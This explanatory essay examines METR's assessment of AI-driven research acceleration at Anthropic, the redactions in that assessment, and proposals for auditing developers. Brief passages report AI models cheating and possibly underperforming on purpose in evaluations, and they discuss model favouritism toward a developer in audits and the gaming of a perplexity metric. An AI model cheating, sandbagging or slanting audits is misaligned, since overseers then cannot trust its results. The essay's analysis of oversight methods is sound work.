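Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on it. Readers might have expected Anthropic to keep this check, since it calls computing power one of the easier inputs to verify.

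### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is a trend in the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's index merges many benchmarks into one scale by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. It then finds the values that best predict the observed scores from

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

On a benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with 160 should score 73%. At 180 the expected score is 95%, and at 190 it is 98%. A ten-point gain in capability therefore adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the benchmark's range but only three near the top. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so small errors in the scores can turn into large errors on the index.

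METR calculated that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, so the past year brought nearly two years of progress at the old pace. Other ways of analyzing the data gave different answers.

| Analysis | Current rate relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative assumptions | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
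| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Those assumptions matter because the index has no natural unit. For example, models might gain ten points in each of two years. If a different assumption stretches the upper half of the scale by 50%, the same test results show gains of 10 and 15 points, which is a 1.5-fold acceleration instead of steady progress. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

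METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Brinsa also says that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes any later increase look larger.

The unreleased models also helped METR tell a lasting speedup from a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. Suppose the old rate was 10 points a year. A 9-point jump followed by the old rate gives a gain of 19 points after a year, and so does a lasting rate of 19 points a year. After 18 months, the jump gives 24 points and the faster rate gives 28.5. Later models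 can distinguish the two explanations, and METR had some that the public did not. Those models made a lasting change look more likely and raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

The table shows that the public evidence alone is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Most of the METR team settled on a rate of about two, but they based that judgment partly on the withheld evidence, so the table doesn't show how strong the case for it is.

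### Why "12 times faster" can fit with "twice as fast"

In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, employees voted with emoji on how much the most capable internal model sped up their work in October, and the average was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and surveys of individual speed-ups have a poor record of accuracy. Even if every vote were accurate, the models would not necessarily improve 12 times as fast. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for computing power, and ten quick experiments may find nothing.

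Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the staff would have to be. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on its training computation and on the efficiency of the algorithms. If each contributed half of past progress and computation keeps growing as before, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra allows for further uncertainty and uses 2 to 3.
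2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, output rises with the square root of labor. Labor must then become 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the factor has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra arrives at roughly 10.

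That is close to the polls' 12, but the match depends on the formula. By the rule of thumb that Kwa used, which has an exponent of 0.55, an uplift of only about 3.5 would double the rate of progress, and an uplift of 12 would make it nearly four times as fast. Two reasonable formulas give such different results from the same polls that the polls can't confirm METR's estimate.

### Where the 80% comes from

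METR guesses, without calculating the figure from a formula, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. It thinks much of the initial speed-up in late 2025 probably had causes besides AI, but that these mattered less by October 2026.

In interviews, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff agreed broadly enough on AI's present limits for METR to report that it can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". METR's reasons for believing that AI's share is so large are redacted.

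Forecasters have used the guess anyway. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start with a doubled pace of progress, attribute 80% of the speed-up to AI, and calculate that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This matches 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74, which assumes that the effects of different causes multiply. With the same 80% share, paces of 1.3 and 3, the extremes that wouldn't surprise METR, would give factors of about 1.2 and 2.4. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, and their speed-up calculation uses a share that outsiders can't check.

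### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the material it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR on what the redacted material showed and how much it should count.

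This requires a lot of trust from readers, because METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret it. A second team with the same data might have concluded differently. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most consequential finding in the assessment, but the details behind it are withheld.

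Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers accelerate. METR reported this reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the information was also commercially sensitive. Anthropic's argument has some force, because a chart showing which part of training improved fastest would persuade an outsider but also show a rival where to invest. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and a reader can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

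An evaluator with the full text can at least judge the redactions. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed, among other things, how much Anthropic had redacted and whether its stated reasons were sound.

A developer's formal rights over an outside review are a poor guide to how much the public gets to see. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October review of a different part of its August risk report, but it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal version of the report. In November, METR had far better access, and Anthropic redacted far more of what METR had learned.

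### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's statements about its own speed-up changed considerably during 2026. Its February risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the danger from automated research was very low. In May, METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. In a survey of 20 people, one answer moves the result by five percentage points. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

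Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had similar doubts about the later survey in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the group asks Anthropic to state its own view precisely, to leave such surveys out of system cards if the company thinks they reveal little, and ideally to let a third party question the staff.

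In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors this meant the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

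The public sentence was defensible but uninformative, because it would have been equally true of an estimate of 1.2. If an estimate of 1.97 has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true value exceeds 2 is 46%. Anthropic's suspicion that its figure was too high would lower that chance without making it small. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

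The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubled rate of progress. As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 5, METR said the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed too. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

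METR's estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic's observed progress crossed the threshold, because METR compared the current pace with the average over 19 months, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above the average, a speed-up of 1.9 shrinks to about 1.6. Anthropic based its statement on expectations, which avoids this problem but makes the statement harder to check because METR could not publish details of the forecasts.

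### Standard metrics

One remedy is for every developer to publish the same figures on research automation at regular intervals. Anthropic has begun to publish its own, including the share of research that Claude leads. Outsiders can use such figures to make forecasts. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027.

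Companies would have to agree on definitions first. Suppose AI leads 90 tasks that take an hour each, and people lead ten that take 50 hours each. AI then leads 90% of the tasks but only 15% of the work. A company that wanted to look fast could report the 90%, and one that wanted to stay below a threshold could report the 15%. Anthropic's figures rely on a Claude model as the judge, so a trend in them could partly reflect a change in that model.

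Without standard metrics, outsiders use substitutes such as revenue, which can mislead even when the figures are accurate. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading developers grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If two companies started with revenues of 95 and 5 and grew 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, their combined growth would rise from 3.8-fold in the first year to 5.5-fold in the third without either company accelerating.

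### Embedded assessors

Someone would still need to check the records behind a standard metric. In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, an arrangement it compares to a bank's resident examiners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, so they can't hold shares in the company. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

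The August report is a good argument for assessors, because only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference in wording. Informed outsiders without access can also be badly wrong. For example, Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The comparison with bank examiners, however, makes the current arrangement seem stronger than it is. Examiners have legal powers, while METR could look only at what Anthropic agreed to show it. Assessors can't do their job if they lose access, and they come from a small group of specialists who might later work for the companies they judge. More assessors with different funders would reduce this dependence but increase the risk of leaks, and the public still couldn't examine the basis for their conclusions.

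### Full research transparency

Developers could instead publish the evidence itself, including training metrics, estimates of algorithmic progress and the results of internal experiments. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for moving in this direction. Auditors can verify a claim only if there are settled methods for testing it, and research on the loss of control over AI doesn't have them yet. For example, companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. If the evidence stays with a few experts, other researchers can't find their mistakes or develop better methods.

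With all the data, for example, dozens of groups could test which assumptions behind METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 hold up. But as Anthropic points out, publishing would also show rivals how to go faster. If every developer published at once, none would gain an advantage, but all might speed up, which people worried about the pace of AI want to avoid.

Delaying publication would reduce this drawback, but also some of the benefit. If a company is progressing twice as fast as before, evidence published after six months misses what used to be a year's worth of progress. The evidence could also go to a public authority. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena doesn't require the company's consent, but legislators would need expert help to interpret the data, and the public might still not see it.

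### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested a yardstick from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words or word parts that actually come next, its perplexity is

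(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

The measure is attractive to outside checkers because it takes little compute, needs no model judge, and doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark with a maximum score. An auditor could also choose texts written after the model's training ended, so the model could not have memorized them.

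Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. The first and third objections are connected, because reinforcement learning can make a model far better at writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer at the limit could therefore keep increasing its models' abilities while their measured perplexity stayed the same.

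A developer could game perplexity with little skill by having the model spread its probabilities more evenly before the test. If that halved the probability of every correct word in the example, perplexity would double to 8, while the model could still rank the possible next words in the same order. Auditors could detect this from the model's parameters but not from the perplexity score alone. Perplexity may be useful as one of several measures, but a limit based only on perplexity would give developers an incentive to pursue the kind of progress it doesn't measure.

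### What AI assistants could add

AI already does some of the auditing. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR used Anthropic's models for data analysis in the November assessment. Kwa had Claude check the mathematics behind the estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic, but no other person checked it.

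Reading logs is the most obvious way to do more. At ten minutes per transcript, two and a half people could read 600 in a 40-hour week, out of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's monitoring flags. If an assistant picked out the most suspicious 1%, a slightly larger team could read those 1,000, but the team would also have to sample the other 99% to learn what the assistant misses.

AI assistants could also trace claims. METR already compares versions of a developer's report by hand. It received both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An assistant could compare the versions sentence by sentence, link each figure to its source and list the places where the public wording is weaker than the evidence. For example, it could easily flag "Not yet by a factor of 2" if the private text says that a factor above two is plausible.

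A more ambitious idea is to have an assistant answer questions about confidential records. METR and the developer would agree on the questions in advance, such as whether the withheld measures on their own imply a speed-up above 1.5, or whether any of them shows no acceleration. The assistant would read the records inside the company's systems, and only its answers would leave. Twenty yes-or-no answers reveal at most 20 bits, far less than a single chart of training results. Even a few bits can be sensitive if they reveal that a particular method works, so both sides would have to vet the questions.

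The closest anyone has come to an outside check is the "assurance checklist" that METR gave OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its test results, but OpenAI's own staff wrote those answers. An AI assistant with access to the company's records could replace this self-report with a check, if the company did not control the assistant.

### When the developer controls the assistant

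An auditor who uses Claude to check Anthropic's claims relies on a model that Anthropic trained. Evidence of favoritism between models is limited so far. Models preferred their own output to better human work in Epoch AI's tests, while Claude's leniency toward papers by Anthropic's models was not statistically significant. An auditor could test the AI assistant by planting false claims in the records. If it catches all of 59 planted errors, its miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 5%, because an assistant that missed 5% of them would catch all 59 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The test is unreliable if the assistant can recognize planted errors, or if the company's real misstatements are subtler. Using a rival's model would avoid the conflict of interest, but no company wants to send its secrets to a competitor. An open-weight model on the auditor's own machines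 would avoid both problems but be somewhat less capable.

Better training can't make an AI assistant's report reliable if the developer withholds records. Suppose 30 of a company's 1,000 transcripts contradict its public statement, and the company hands over 950 that include none of those 30. A perfect assistant would read all 950 and truthfully report that it found no contradictions. Companies could make withholding harder by giving an auditor a digital fingerprint of each transcript when it is created, so that the auditor could detect later changes and deletions. The auditor would still miss a transcript that was never fingerprinted, unless it could compare the total number with an independent quantity, such as the computing power used.

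A company that controls publication can withhold an honest answer and publish a more favorable one. If an assistant wrongly gave the company a favorable verdict 20% of the time, a company that could run five independent audits and publish only the best would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one such verdict. To prevent this, the parties would have to register the questions before the audit and publish every answer, including each refusal. METR had part of this protection at Anthropic because it could disclose that redactions had taken place, which is also how the public knows that Anthropic withdrew the check on its computing power.
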